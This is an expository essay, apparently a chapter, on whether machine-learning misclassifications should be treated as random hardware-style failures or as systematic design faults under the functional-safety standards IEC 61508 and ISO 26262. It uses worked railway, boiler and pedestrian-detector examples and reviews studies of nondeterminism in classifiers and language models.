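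A developer whose network meets the target error rate may stop improving it. Kläs and colleagues therefore ask for two separate arguments, one that the network meets its target and another that the developer has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Their example is a warning against operator mistakes that carry so little risk that nobody has bothered with a warning before. Even a warning that often fails to sound is better than none, so the target would be much looser than anything in IEC 61508, and a careless developer could meet it with a poor detector. Under the second argument, the developer must still remove faults that are easy to remove.

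### Braband and Schäbe's argument

In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jens Braband and Hendrik Schäbe go further than Kläs and colleagues by counting the network's errors toward the limit on random failures. Braband works for Siemens Mobility, which makes railway signalling, and Schäbe for TÜV Rheinland, a German testing and certification company.

They begin with the hazard analysis, which treats a control system as a black box and covers only what happens if it misbehaves. A trained network with a safety task therefore needs a SIL, which engineers determine in the usual way. A nursing robot that gives out medicine would need one, but an assistance system that a person can always override normally would not. Only the rules for checking that the system has reached its SIL may differ for a trained network.

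Braband and Schäbe then describe the network as a statistical model and compare training it to linear regression, which fits a straight line to a set of points. In 1973 the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed four small data sets for which the fitted line and the usual summary statistics agree to at least two decimal places. In the first set the points scatter around the line as they should. In the second they follow a curve, in the third a single outlier tilts the line, and in the fourth one distant point alone determines the slope. Judged only by the statistics, all four fits would seem equally good.

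Developers of a network can make the same mistakes. They may choose an unsuitable form of model, collect unrepresentative data, overlook outliers or measure the fit in a way that hides important errors. Braband and Schäbe say that if a team can't adequately answer questions about these issues, its model may have systematic flaws. Their argument for a random-failure budget therefore allows for systematic failures too, and they still want an assessor to analyse the model in depth.

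They use the budget for random failures because the parameters come from a sample of data. Another sample would have given other values, so they treat the parameters as random quantities and conclude that the system's later decisions are also random, with some probability of error. They read IEC 61508 as requiring a system to be predictable, which means that development measures make systematic failures negligible and that random failures are sufficiently rare. A trained network is predictable only statistically, which they think is acceptable if part of the budget for dangerous random failures goes to the algorithm.

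IEC 61508 advises against artificial intelligence at SIL 2 and above. Braband and Schäbe answer that this advice concerns programs that correct faults or reconfigure a running system, which would make the system's response to a fault unpredictable. A network that performs the control function from the start is part of the design, not a reaction to a fault.

The weakest step in Braband and Schäbe's argument is the one from random parameters to random decisions. Training may involve chance, but a frozen network always gives the same output for the same input. Braband and Schäbe could drop this step, because even a fixed program has a failure probability when its inputs arrive at random, as their own worked example shows.

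### A classifier that learns one threshold

The example system sorts objects into two groups, "left" and "right", by a single measured number. For instance, the number could be the amount of light that reaches a sensor from a beam across a level crossing, which is low when something blocks the beam ("left") and high when the crossing is clear ("right"). Readings in each group follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean *m* and standard deviation σ. The classifier reports "left" if the reading is at most a threshold *z*, and "right" otherwise.

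The dangerous mistake is to report a blocked crossing as clear. Its probability, α, is the share of blocked readings that lie above the threshold:

α = 1 − Φ((*z* − *m*) / σ)

Here *m* and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the blocked readings, and Φ(*u*) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than *u* standard deviations above its mean. If blocked readings have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4, a threshold of 27.8 gives an α of about 0.025, because 2.5 per cent of a normal distribution lies more than 1.96 standard deviations above the mean. The rule is deterministic, so α is a probability only because nobody knows which reading will come next.

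In practice the engineers have to estimate the mean and spread from a sample of blocked readings. Braband and Schäbe allow for this by replacing each estimate with the upper end of a confidence interval, since a higher mean and a larger spread both put more blocked readings above the threshold. (The formulas printed in their paper use the lower limit for the mean, but they specify the upper one in the text.) Each limit has a probability γ of being wrong.

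The next demand can therefore go wrong in two ways. Either both limits are right and the reading lies above the threshold anyway, which has a probability of at most α, or at least one limit is wrong, which has a probability of at most 2γ. Braband and Schäbe add the two and charge α + 2γ to the algorithm. For a SIL 1 function, whose probability of failure on demand must not exceed 0.1, they suggest this division:

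| Share of the budget | Probability |
|---|---|
| Hardware failures | 0.05 |
| Algorithm: dangerous misclassification, α | 0.025 |
| Algorithm: wrong limit for the mean, γ | 0.0125 |
| Algorithm: wrong limit for the spread, γ | 0.0125 |
| Whole function | 0.1 |

They leave the rest of the calculation to the reader. For the light beam, suppose a sample of 100 blocked readings has a mean of 20 and a spread of 4. With γ = 0.0125, the upper limit for the mean is 0.23 sample spreads above the sample mean, and the upper limit for the spread is 1.19 times the sample spread. The threshold has to be 1.96 times the upper limit for the spread, added to the upper limit for the mean, which gives 20 + 4 × (0.23 + 1.96 × 1.19), or about 30.2. The next table repeats this for other sample sizes. Its last column uses an assumed mean of 40 and spread of 5 for readings from a clear crossing.

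| Blocked readings in the sample | Threshold | Clear crossings reported as blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 34.3 | 13% |
| 100 | 30.2 | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 28.5 | 1.1% |
| Mean and spread known exactly | 27.8 | 0.8% |

All four versions stay within the algorithm's budget of 0.05. A railway with little data can make the same safety claim as one with a lot, but it has to set a higher threshold and stop more trains unnecessarily. This feature is attractive because engineers can see the extra stops caused by their ignorance about the model, and can reduce them by collecting more readings.

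However, α and γ are probabilities of different things. If the limits are right, dangerous misclassifications are spread over many demands at many crossings, much as relay failures are. γ, by contrast, describes what the engineers know about the mean and spread, and Braband and Schäbe say it should be read in the Bayesian sense, as a degree of belief. If a thousand crossings use the same learned threshold and one of the limits is wrong, that limit is wrong at all of them. Adding α and 2γ gives a cautious figure for the next demand at one crossing, but half the algorithm's budget is not a failure rate that anyone could observe in service.

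### Representative data and a known model

Braband and Schäbe call their example academic because it assumes that the true model is known. If the readings in each group are normally distributed, its mean and variance describe it completely, but someone would have to justify that assumption for a real system.

The assumption matters more as the target becomes stricter. Suppose one blocked reading in a thousand comes from a vehicle with polished sides that reflects the light to the sensor, giving a reading of 40. Every threshold in the table lets this vehicle through. A sample of 100 blocked readings has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no such vehicle, and the engineers would then see nothing wrong with the bell curve. At SIL 1 these vehicles add only 0.001 to the error rate, when the algorithm is allowed 0.05. At SIL 4 the whole function may fail on at most 0.0001 of demands, so if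 the algorithm again gets half of that, these vehicles alone produce 20 times the errors it is allowed. The case for a measured error rate is therefore much better for modest targets, where a sample of practical size contains the errors that make up most of the total.

Braband and Schäbe also require the training data to come from an environment typical of the system's use, and every copy of the system to operate in a similar one. They suggest that the supplier may have to restrict where customers can use it. A misclassified training point near the boundary between two groups may represent a whole region of similar inputs that the network also gets wrong, so counting errors in the training data is not enough. They would accept a model only if it classifies all the training data correctly or engineers can calculate its error probability well.

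A good service record could in theory replace analysis of the model. Braband and Schäbe say that SIL 4 requires 3 × 10⁸ hours without a failure, which is about 34,000 years for a single unit, and that experience shows how hard it is to collect so many hours. The alternative is to analyse the model, which becomes harder as the model becomes more flexible.

Braband and Schäbe see two ways out. Either the AI system needs no SIL because its mistakes are harmless, or a simple conventional system with the necessary SIL checks its dangerous decisions and can block them. Neither option relies on the network for safety, so they evidently did not think that their budget could yet justify a network that makes safety decisions alone. They also set other researchers a test problem that sounds easy. Points on a plane belong to two groups, the rule that separates them is unknown, and the decision has a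 SIL. The problem is to find assumptions that would support a safety case for a classifier, and practical ways to check them.

Two years later Braband and Schäbe (2022), in *The application of artificial intelligence in railway technology for safety-relevant applications*, reported that nobody had yet made such a case for an AI system solely responsible for a safety decision. They now divided the task in two. The hardware and the code that runs the network have to meet the usual requirements for their SIL, which should be easy for the code because it only implements a fairly simple formula. They treated the trained model separately because it "is not deterministic" and makes decisions with certain probabilities. The division is sensible because it separates bugs in the code from errors in what the network has learned, but this description of the model is misleading if the model is frozen.

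### A failure rate called λ_AI

Henrik Putzer, of the Munich research institute fortiss, proposed a more direct analogy with hardware in a 2019 talk. He suggested a quantity for AI called λ_AI, modelled on the failure rate λ that engineers use for relays and valves. Braband and Schäbe complained in both of their articles that he had not defined it precisely. But Putzer did not want a number to replace careful development. In *Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems*, Putzer and Wozniak blame unstructured, ad hoc development for much of the difficulty in certifying such systems. They propose a lifecycle that produces the evidence for a safety argument step by step, and a German set of rules draws on it.

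Other engineers adopted λ_AI hesitantly. Pepperl+Fuchs' *3. SIL-Slam* (2022), a set of slides from a German meeting on functional safety, includes a talk by Marco Knödler of the industrial services company Yncoris. He drew one budget for hardware and a second for "random errors" in the AI's behaviour, which he attributed to the data, the learning and the model, and he put a question mark beside the idea. He also added λ_AI to the formula for a single-channel system's probability of failure on demand. He ended with a slogan from an article he had co-written, that it is better to be systematically right than randomly wrong.

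The formula, in its simplest form the boiler trip's λT/2, shows why λ_AI needs a definition. If λ_AI is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, testing monthly instead of yearly seems to cut the failure probability from 2.2 × 10⁻³ to 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, even though tests don't change what a frozen network gets wrong.

A usable definition of λ_AI would multiply the probability of a miss on each demand by the number of demands per hour. Delseny and colleagues do this for a recogniser that misses one obstacle in a thousand. It fails 0.06 times an hour in a city, where it meets an obstacle every minute, and 0.001 times an hour in the countryside, where it meets one an hour. This makes the meaning of λ_AI clear, although its value is sixty times higher in the city than in the countryside.

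### Error rates that vary like temperature

Hardware can also have different failure probabilities at different temperatures. In *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, Kaindl and Kramer (2020) conjecture that engineers can handle a classifier's different operating situations the same way.

An engineer can average a detector's miss rates by day and by night in the same way as a relay's failure rates at different temperatures. If a relay fails at a rate of 1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at 40 °C and 4 × 10⁻⁷ at 70 °C, and it spends a quarter of its time at the higher temperature, its average rate is 1.75 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. But temperature is a single measurable quantity, and physical laws describe its effect. The SIL-Slam slides mention one of them, the Arrhenius equation, which relates temperature to the speed of chemical reactions. An engineer who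 knows a relay's rate at 40 °C and 70 °C can therefore estimate it at 55 °C. Nobody has a comparable law for estimating a detector's miss rate in fog from its rates in sunshine and rain, so the analogy holds only for conditions in which somebody has tested the detector.

Kaindl and Kramer partly recognise this. They would restrict a classifier to an "applicability domain", a range of inputs between known cases where its error rates must stay below set limits. For future systems, they suggest a layer that recognises the situation and selects a suitable model, such as one for a Californian highway or one for an old Italian city.

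The temperature comparison is part of a larger proposal for calculating the failure probability of a learned component. Kaindl and Kramer want to hold such components to a higher standard than ISO 26262 sets for ordinary software, which does not need a failure probability. Developers would train a network, estimate its error in controlled experiments, and calculate an upper limit on its true error, called a generalisation error bound. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true error is no larger than this bound, which is the observed error plus a margin that depends on the training data, the type of model and δ. If the bound is too high, developers would train again with more data. The hazard analysis would then use the bound, which is safer than using the observed error directly.

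For deep networks, the margins were too large to be very useful. Kaindl and Kramer admit that the bounds they had differed from the measured errors by orders of magnitude. Delseny and colleagues calculate that, under a classical bound, a model with a complexity measure of 10⁵ would need about 10¹⁵ training examples to reduce the margin to 10⁻⁵. Testing a network on images it has never seen takes far fewer examples, because the precision of the test does not depend on the model's complexity. Kläs and colleagues, for example, used 100,000 images in their stop-sign test.

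Repeated training can also violate the bound's assumption that the training data have the same distribution as the inputs on the road. This happens if developers keep adding rare and difficult cases until the bound is low enough. Kaindl and Kramer say that developers must take care to preserve this assumption, and describe their own use of the statistics as heuristic.

They also define a failure as the complete loss of a component's ability to do its job, and an error as a wrong answer. By that definition a missed pedestrian is not a failure, since the detector may well find the next one. Yet they want to calculate the probability of failure from the error rate. The safety function connects the two. If the car needs to brake for this pedestrian, a wrong answer from the detector means the braking function has failed on this demand, whatever the detector does a second later.

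### "Stochastic by nature"

Delseny and colleagues base their case against current software standards on the claim that all machine learning models are "stochastic by nature" and so make random errors. Their argument uses "random" in three senses.

The case starts from the distinction used in measurement, where a random error makes repeated measurements of the same quantity differ, while a systematic error gives the same wrong value each time the measurement is repeated in the same way. By this test, the misclassifications of a network with fixed weights are systematic.

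Delseny and colleagues then quote ISO 26262 on random hardware failures, but write "error" where the standard has "failure". They explain in a footnote that they changed the word for consistency. The change makes scatter in measurements and a worn-out relay look like examples of the same thing, although the standard's definition contains nothing about variation between measurements.

The third sense comes from machine learning, where a model's expected error includes bias, caused by wrong assumptions in the learning algorithm, and variance, caused by sensitivity to small changes in the training data. Suppose a team trains ten networks on different samples of photographs and shows them all the same picture of a pedestrian at dusk. Seven detect the pedestrian and three don't. Variance describes this disagreement between the networks. A car would use only one of them, and that network would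 give the same result every time it processed this picture.

Delseny and colleagues warn that this part of their work may contain inconsistent vocabulary and concepts, and they urge great care with probabilities in machine learning. Other writers repeat the conclusion with less support. In *VEDLIoT*, a report on a European project to make deep learning more energy-efficient, Kaiser, Griessl and colleagues (2022) write that deep learning's "probabilistic nature" ends the assumption that software has only systematic faults, because nobody can absolutely guarantee that a network will perform as intended. But nobody can guarantee that for a large conventional program either, and safety engineers still class its faults as systematic.

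These objections do not defeat Delseny and colleagues' practical suggestion that a system's specification should state an acceptable error rate for its model, as it does for a hardware component. The suggestion requires only a trustworthy estimate of how often the model will be wrong in use.

They also suggest how much attention the rate deserves. If a model's uncertainty is well above the acceptable risk, careful software development can't make the system safe enough, and it needs an independent safeguard. If the uncertainty is well below the acceptable risk, engineering faults matter more, and the existing standards are enough. In between, the designers have to keep the combined risk from both within the acceptable level. The network that reads the boiler's dial is in this middle range. It misreads 4 in 1,000 dangerous pressures, and the limit for the whole trip is 10 in 1,000, so the designers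 can't ignore either its misreadings or possible faults in its code.

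## What is the case for treating every misclassification as a design fault?

The network that reads the boiler's dial misreads 4 dangerous pressures in 1,000. Engineers who favour a failure budget start from that rate, while others start from the four images, which the network will misread every time it is shown them until a developer changes something. This second group regards an error that anyone can reproduce, and that a developer could have prevented, as a design defect, however rare it is.

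### Checking the definition clause by clause

IEC 61508 defines a systematic failure as one that is deterministically related to a cause and can be eliminated only by changing the design or something similar. The first condition seems easy to satisfy, because if a frozen detector misses a pedestrian in low sun, it and every copy of it will miss him whenever they process the same image.

A failure can be repeatable without being systematic, though. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), an entry in an online dictionary of electrical terms, repeats the definition from IEC 61508 word for word. The IEC, the international body that publishes the standard, also has a second definition, which covers failures that consistently occur under particular conditions of handling, storage or use. A note to that definition warns that "not all reproducible failures are systematic". Ladkin attributes such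 discrepancies partly to separate committees with almost no members in common. The warning makes sense for hardware, because a relay that has welded shut through wear fails every test until somebody replaces it.

The origin of the error therefore matters more. According to another note to the second definition, the cause of a systematic failure lies in the specification, design, manufacture, installation, operation or maintenance. The detector's developers chose the training images, the arrangement of the network's layers, the training procedure and the labelling instructions. If they collected too few photographs with a low sun, the miss results from their choice. Nothing has degraded, because the network's weights are numbers, which don't wear out.

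The remaining clause of the definition concerns the remedy. Replacing the camera and computer with new ones of the same type won't help, because every copy of the detector has the same weights. The developers could retrain the network, choose a different architecture, add a radar, or forbid drivers from using the system when the sun is low. That last remedy changes the operating procedure, which the definition also allows. It doesn't matter whether training counts as design or manufacture, because the definition includes both.

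So the miss fits the definition exactly. Calling it a random hardware failure would require showing that some hardware has degraded. Braband and Schäbe's appeal to random parameters doesn't show this, because chance in the selection of training data is not a degradation mechanism.

The argument is hard to fault as a reading of the standard, but it only settles which definition applies. The standard treats systematic failures differently because engineers usually can't predict them but can remove their causes. The argument assumes that both are true of a trained network.

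### From a flaw in training to a missed pedestrian

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, examined whether machine learning brings new kinds of fault (a flaw in a component) and failure (what goes wrong because of it) into a car. They found that some faults on published lists are not specific to neural networks. If a neuron randomly changes its connections while the network is running, for example, the problem is in the ordinary software underneath. Other faults are specific to machine learning, such as an unsuitable network topology, a faulty learning algorithm or a poor training set.

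Salay and colleagues argue, however, that a fault in training can only raise the error rate of the finished component, and that each error is an incorrect output for some input. Most failures of programmed software are also incorrect outputs. If the pressure settles at 10.5 bar, high enough that the boiler should shut down, a program with the threshold mistyped as 11 and a network that misreads the dial as 9 will both leave it running. Salay and colleagues conclude that engineers can analyse the failures of a learned component as they would those of any other software, using the existing recommendations in ISO 26262. They want new requirements only for finding the faults, for instance with tools that trace misclassifications to bad training data.

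This puts learned components in the same category as programs, but it doesn't show that engineers should refuse to give them a failure rate. Salay and colleagues describe the effect of a fault as a higher error rate, and they say that designers must assume a learned component will fail periodically. They object to relying too heavily on the estimated rate because it has only a statistical guarantee, and the rate a car experiences over a finite number of inputs may differ from it.

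In *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (2020), Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger describe the insufficiencies of a deep neural network (DNN) as "systematic and latent weaknesses". They work for the car-parts supplier Valeo and for Volkswagen, and their paper concerns highly automated driving (HAD). In their account, a weakness has no visible effect until particular data, the triggering event, reach the network and produce an error. The error may then cause the whole driving system to fail, depending on the system and on how critical the situation is.

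One of their examples is a network that was trained on European-looking cities and is less accurate in Asia. The weakness exists once training ends, but nobody in Munich would notice it. Suppose the network fails to recognise a food cart in Bangkok. The error has no consequences if the cart is on the pavement, but if the cart is in the car's lane, the car may hit it.

Sämann and colleagues divide the causes of insufficiencies into acquired and inherited ones. Acquired causes arise during development, from the specification, the data, the choice of topology, the training and the post-processing. Inherited causes come from the principles of present AI technology, and they accept these as given. This complicates the view that every misclassification is a design fault. If some insufficiencies are inherited, more careful development won't remove them, and the only design change that would is to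 not use a neural network.

Their account could also become circular. They acknowledge that insufficiencies are hard to detect because they become apparent only on data that cause errors. If a missed pedestrian is the only sign of a weakness, the weakness does little to explain the miss. It explains much more if someone can find it beforehand. Sämann and colleagues suggest using heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that contributed most to the network's answer. An expert might discover that a detector relies only on certain parts of the body, and predict that it will miss people when a parked car hides those parts. If the prediction is right, the weakness is a design fault in much the same sense as the mistyped threshold.

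### An average can hide a group that always fails

Another practical argument for the label is that a failure budget may excuse a hazard that the developer knows about and could correct. The low-sun detector was within the SIL 2 range in the first city, so that result alone gives its developer no reason to help the pedestrians the detector always misses. To prevent this, Kläs and colleagues also require that risk be as low as reasonably practicable, but a developer who only has to count misses against a budget for random failures could ignore that requirement.

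The average may also hide who bears the risk. Suppose engineers test two pedestrian detectors on the same 100,000 labelled pedestrians, of whom 1,000 use a wheelchair.

| Pedestrians | Number in test | Missed by detector A | Missed by detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| On foot | 99,000 | 0 | 990 |
| In a wheelchair | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| All | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Overall accuracy | | 99% | 99% |

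Both detectors miss one pedestrian in a hundred. Detector A has never detected a wheelchair user but detects everyone else, so its emergency brake is useless to wheelchair users. Detector B has a one in a hundred chance of missing a pedestrian in either group. An assessor who looks only at the total would treat the two detectors alike.

A stricter limit reduces how large the hidden group can be but doesn't rule it out. In the stop-sign example of Kläs and colleagues, a model passes if it misses fewer than 149 of 100,000 images. The model could miss every image of a type of sign that accounts for 100 of them and still pass with up to 48 other misses.

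The test set may not even contain the group. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* discusses a simple rule that recognises a pedestrian as an upright figure with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs. Nearly everything that satisfies the rule is a pedestrian, but somebody who uses a wheelchair or has lost an arm doesn't satisfy it. If a team used this rule to collect its photographs, neither the training set nor the test set would include wheelchair users, and detector A would score 100 per cent. The misses would come from a bad specification of the data, which the team can correct.

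The same work recommends that data sets represent high-risk inputs more heavily, so that the error rate is lower where mistakes do more harm. For the wheelchair users, this takes a modest amount of data. If a detector finds all of 299 randomly chosen wheelchair users, the engineers can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 1 per cent of all wheelchair users, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. An ordinary sample would need about 30,000 pedestrians to include that many wheelchair users, so photographing them deliberately is much cheaper.

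Supporters of a measured rate can reply that they could set a separate limit for each group, which would expose detector A immediately. But somebody has to think of the group first, and an engineer who regards each miss as a possible design fault has a reason to look for what the misses have in common. Hardware engineers do the same. If most of the failed relays came from one week's production, they would suspect a mistake at the factory, and IEC 61508 classes failures caused by the manufacturing process as systematic. The argument is therefore strongest where misses form a pattern, and how often they do so in real detectors has to be measured.

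### Are the causes deterministic?

In December 2019, Ladkin sent the System Safety mailing list a link to a classification of machine learning failures published by Microsoft. Derek Jones saw little new in it, replying that machine-learned models "are essentially programs" and that programs don't always behave as people expect.

Bruce Hunter replied to Ladkin that it was a bit too early to dismiss these failures as just software failures or systematic ones. He compared the field to the turn of the century, when companies were rapidly introducing information technology into the systems that control industrial equipment. Yet he granted that, like systematic failures, these failures have a deterministic relation to a cause, which he located in the learning process, the environment and the data.

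Hunter hesitated over the rest of the definition, asking whether a change to the design or the manufacturing process could eliminate the cause. He thought the answer depended partly on when the learning happens. Learning may be part of the design process, after which the developers validate the network and lock it, or the system may keep learning in service and acquire more "systematic faults".

The definition easily fits a locked network, but a network that continues to learn is harder to classify. Suppose a car adapts its detector to the roads it uses, and after a year in the desert it has become worse at recognising people in raincoats, while another car of the same model has not. A mechanic could repair the first car by reinstalling the original weights, much as he would replace a worn relay, but the problem would gradually return if the car stayed in the desert. To the mechanic, this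 looks like wear. The underlying cause is still a design decision, because the developers chose a learning rule that lets the detector forget.

Ladkin questioned whether the relation was deterministic, because of the rounding in trillions of calculations. He also took up Hunter's distinction between locked and learning networks. He recalled that about ten years earlier, NASA had seen some hope of analysing locked networks with Lyapunov functions, which can be used to show that a system settles down instead of running out of control. There was no such hope for networks that continued to learn, although these had worked best in practice. His example was a project to fly an airliner using only engine thrust. He later explained that the project followed the 1989 crash of a DC-10 that had lost all its aerodynamic controls, and that the network learned both before and during the flights.

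Hunter didn't return to the rounding question, so it stayed open. His next message to Ladkin was mostly about government policy and his worry that companies would start using cloud-based AI in safety-related systems.

The doubt about rounding applies more to training than to the finished network. *Why is it so difficult to retrain neural networks* (Warden, 2022) shows how the order of additions can change a sum. If a computer adds 0.00000005 to 1.0, the result rounds back to 1.0, and adding the same amount again changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0000001, which is large enough to change the total. Most of the heavy computation in a neural network consists of long series of multiplications and additions, so the order can affect the results. In a detector whose weights are fixed, this matters mainly for images close to the boundary between two answers. During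 training, each small difference affects the weights used in the next step, so two runs on the same data can produce different networks.

A miss by a frozen detector is therefore normally repeatable. Hunter's "learning process" is a cause of the miss in the sense that a different process would have produced a different network, but it may not be possible to say which step of the process was responsible.

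A deterministic classifier can also change its answer during use, because its inputs change. In March 2018 an experimental Uber car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to Ladkin's article, the car's sensors registered her, but the system's classification of her changed rapidly in the five seconds before the collision. This might look random to an observer, but the car and the woman were both moving, so the sensors produced new data from moment to moment. The technical discussion afterwards concerned the design of the sensing system.

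Even if rounding made some misclassifications vary from run to run, they would not be random hardware failures, because no part has degraded. They would not fit the definition of a systematic failure very well either, because it requires a deterministic relation to a cause, but IEC 61508 has no third class.

### Can anyone find the fault and remove it?

Engineers who prefer a measured rate can accept nearly everything so far, because a deterministic cause does not rule out a probability. In Sämann and colleagues' terms, the weakness is permanent and its trigger occurs by chance. Safety engineers also disagree about failure rates for ordinary programs, whose faults are undisputedly systematic. In *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, Pai (2023) told the mailing list about a committee drafting guidance on AI in aircraft, where opinion was divided over whether models have failure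 rates, just as it had been for conventional software, so the classification alone apparently didn't settle the question there.

A more damaging reply is that nobody can identify the fault behind an individual error. For the boiler, the "certain cause" in the definition is the mistyped 11. When a detector misses a pedestrian in ordinary conditions, the cause might be a shortage of similar photographs, a few wrong labels, too small a network, an unlucky starting point for training, or some combination of these. Correcting any one of them might or might not prevent the miss. Sämann and colleagues list finding the causes of failures in service among the open questions. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* describes the search for faults specific to machine learning as a field "still in its infancy".

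Some errors may have no cause in the network that can be fixed. Retraining can't remove the Bayes error, for instance, which comes from images that people label differently. The car might need a better camera, which would change the car's design but hardly correct a fault in the classifier.

A developer also cannot promise that retraining will remove an error without adding others. Salay and colleagues explain that the usual training methods search for a good set of weights by local improvement, and that the search can end at many different sets. Changing the data may change which one it reaches. Sämann and colleagues consider a network that has to learn a new class of object without getting worse at recognising the old ones. They have no mechanism to recommend for this.

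Suppose the developers of detector A add photographs of wheelchair users and train it again. On the same test, the new detector misses 50 wheelchair users and 300 people on foot.

| Pedestrians | Missed before retraining | Missed after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| On foot | 0 | 300 |
| In a wheelchair | 1,000 | 50 |
| All | 1,000 | 350 |

This detector is better, and the developers were right to look for the cause. But the old detector found all 300 pedestrians whom the new one misses. Fixing a bug in a large program can also introduce new ones, but the programmer can read the changed lines and work out what they affect. The detector's developers can't, so they have to test everything again.

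ISO 26262 usually addresses systematic failures by calling for rigorous methods, many of which can't be used for machine learning. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* calculates the share that remain usable, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. If engineers have a full specification but can't interpret the implementation, about 97 per cent of the testing methods still apply, but only 26 per cent of the verification methods, such as inspecting the design. If they can interpret the implementation but have no full specification, about half of each kind remain. A pedestrian detector has both problems. An assessor who calls its errors design faults therefore commits to a form of assurance that the developers can only partly supply.

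These replies are weaker against errors that share a feature. Nobody needs to understand the individual weights to see that detector A fails on wheelchair users and that its training data contained none. The claim that *every* misclassification is a design fault goes too far, because no one can name the fault behind the remaining, scattered errors or say what would remove it.

Salay and colleagues proposed different safety requirements for functions that engineers can specify completely and for those they can't, rather than concluding that the remainder disqualifies machine learning. Later work by Salay and Czarnecki requires developers to decide before they start whether they can specify a safety requirement completely. If they can, they must program it. "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" could qualify, because radar and signal processing can do the job, but "detect all pedestrians within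 10 metres" could not, because nobody can write down exactly what counts as a pedestrian. Under this rule, choosing a neural network where a program would do is itself a design fault. The boiler's operator would have to put the pressure sensor back, because "trip at 10 bar" is a complete specification.

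## Do real misclassifications behave like independent random events?

Both sides of the dispute rely on testable claims. Engineers who call a misclassification a design fault expect it to recur whenever the model is given the same image. Engineers who assign it a failure rate, as they would for a relay, assume that one miss does not make the next more likely, that misses do not fall mainly on one kind of input, and that the rate stays the same across places and years.

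### Does the same input give the same output?

An image classifier on a fixed computer almost always gives the same image the same classification each time. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) ran four public classifiers twice on 7,854 photographs, and the outputs of the two runs were identical to the last bit. Rane then processed the images in groups of 32 instead of one at a time, restricted the program to a single processor thread, updated the software library and moved from an ordinary processor to a graphics chip. None of these changes altered any classification. Since none of the 7,854 classifications changed, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 4 in 10,000 would change for similar images.

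The rounding that worried Ladkin does occur. When Rane converted the networks for other programs that also calculate with 32-bit numbers, the scores differed slightly, but the winning category never changed. One popular program uses less precise arithmetic by default, which changed 9 of the 7,854 classifications on one network.

Larger differences appear when developers convert a network's 32-bit numbers to 8-bit integers, as they often do for phones and other small devices with limited computing power. Rane did this to ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, with four conversion programs.

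| Program | Classifications that changed | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LiteRT | 2.4% | −0.42 |
| ExecuTorch | 2.5% | −0.48 |
| ONNX Runtime | 4.1% | −0.15 |
| TensorRT | 8.1% | −1.86 |

The ONNX Runtime version has nearly the same accuracy as the original, but it classifies about 320 of the images differently. It corrects 102 errors, introduces 114 new ones, and replaces one wrong answer with another on the remaining hundred or so images. The changes mostly affect images for which the original network's predictions were uncertain. In a typical case, the original network gave "golden retriever" a probability of 0.14 and "cocker spaniel" 0.12, and the LiteRT version reversed the order.

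These conversions hardly bias the overall failure probability, but they make a list of known failures unreliable. A developer who investigated every error of the original ResNet-50 would not know about the 114 new errors in the product. On MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet, the conversions also lowered average accuracy by 3 to 84 percentage points. A failure rate measured on the original network would then be too low, so the team has to test the version it ships.

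The same model file can also give different answers on different computers. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) compares small language models on a Mac and on an RB3, a small embedded computer. One of the models answered 224 of 1,999 questions differently on the two machines. When 20 of these questions were repeated three times on each machine, each machine gave its original answer every time. *Efficient and Mathematically Robust Operations for Certified Neural Networks Inference* (2024) explains that aircraft makers face this problem because they train networks on much faster hardware than an aircraft carries. Errors of this kind are still repeatable, but they depend on the computer as well as the network.

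Results can vary between runs, even on identical data. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports repeating one operation from a popular machine learning library 10,000 times on the same data. An NVIDIA chip gave the same result every time, while an AMD chip gave three different results. The AMD results varied only when the data included repeated positions, and the paper attributes such variation to the order in which the hardware carries out parallel instructions.

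#### Language models at temperature zero

Besides rounding, the output of language models varies because developers deliberately add randomness. A model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the program then draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same question may get a right answer on one run and a wrong answer on the next, so the failure probability for a single input can be anything from 0 to 1. Developers can turn this randomness off by setting a parameter called the temperature to zero, which makes the program always take the most probable token.

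Even at temperature zero, a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025), Horace He and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

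He and colleagues found that the answers differed because of other users' requests. A server processes requests in groups, and the size of the group, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order in which numbers are added. Many people had blamed parallel processors that add numbers in an unpredictable order, but this was not the main cause, since a graphics chip gave identical results when it repeated the same large multiplication 1,000 times. When they rewrote the calculation so that the order no longer depended on the size of the group, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change made the server slower. With a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

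The variation looks random to each user, although every answer has a definite cause. The other users' requests are an unrecorded influence, like the satellite signals that affected the ship's radar. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes another unrecorded influence, found while comparing three types of graphics chip. The software for one model inserted the current date into every prompt, so runs before and after midnight had different inputs. This alone made the answers differ on up to 37.6 per cent of prompts.

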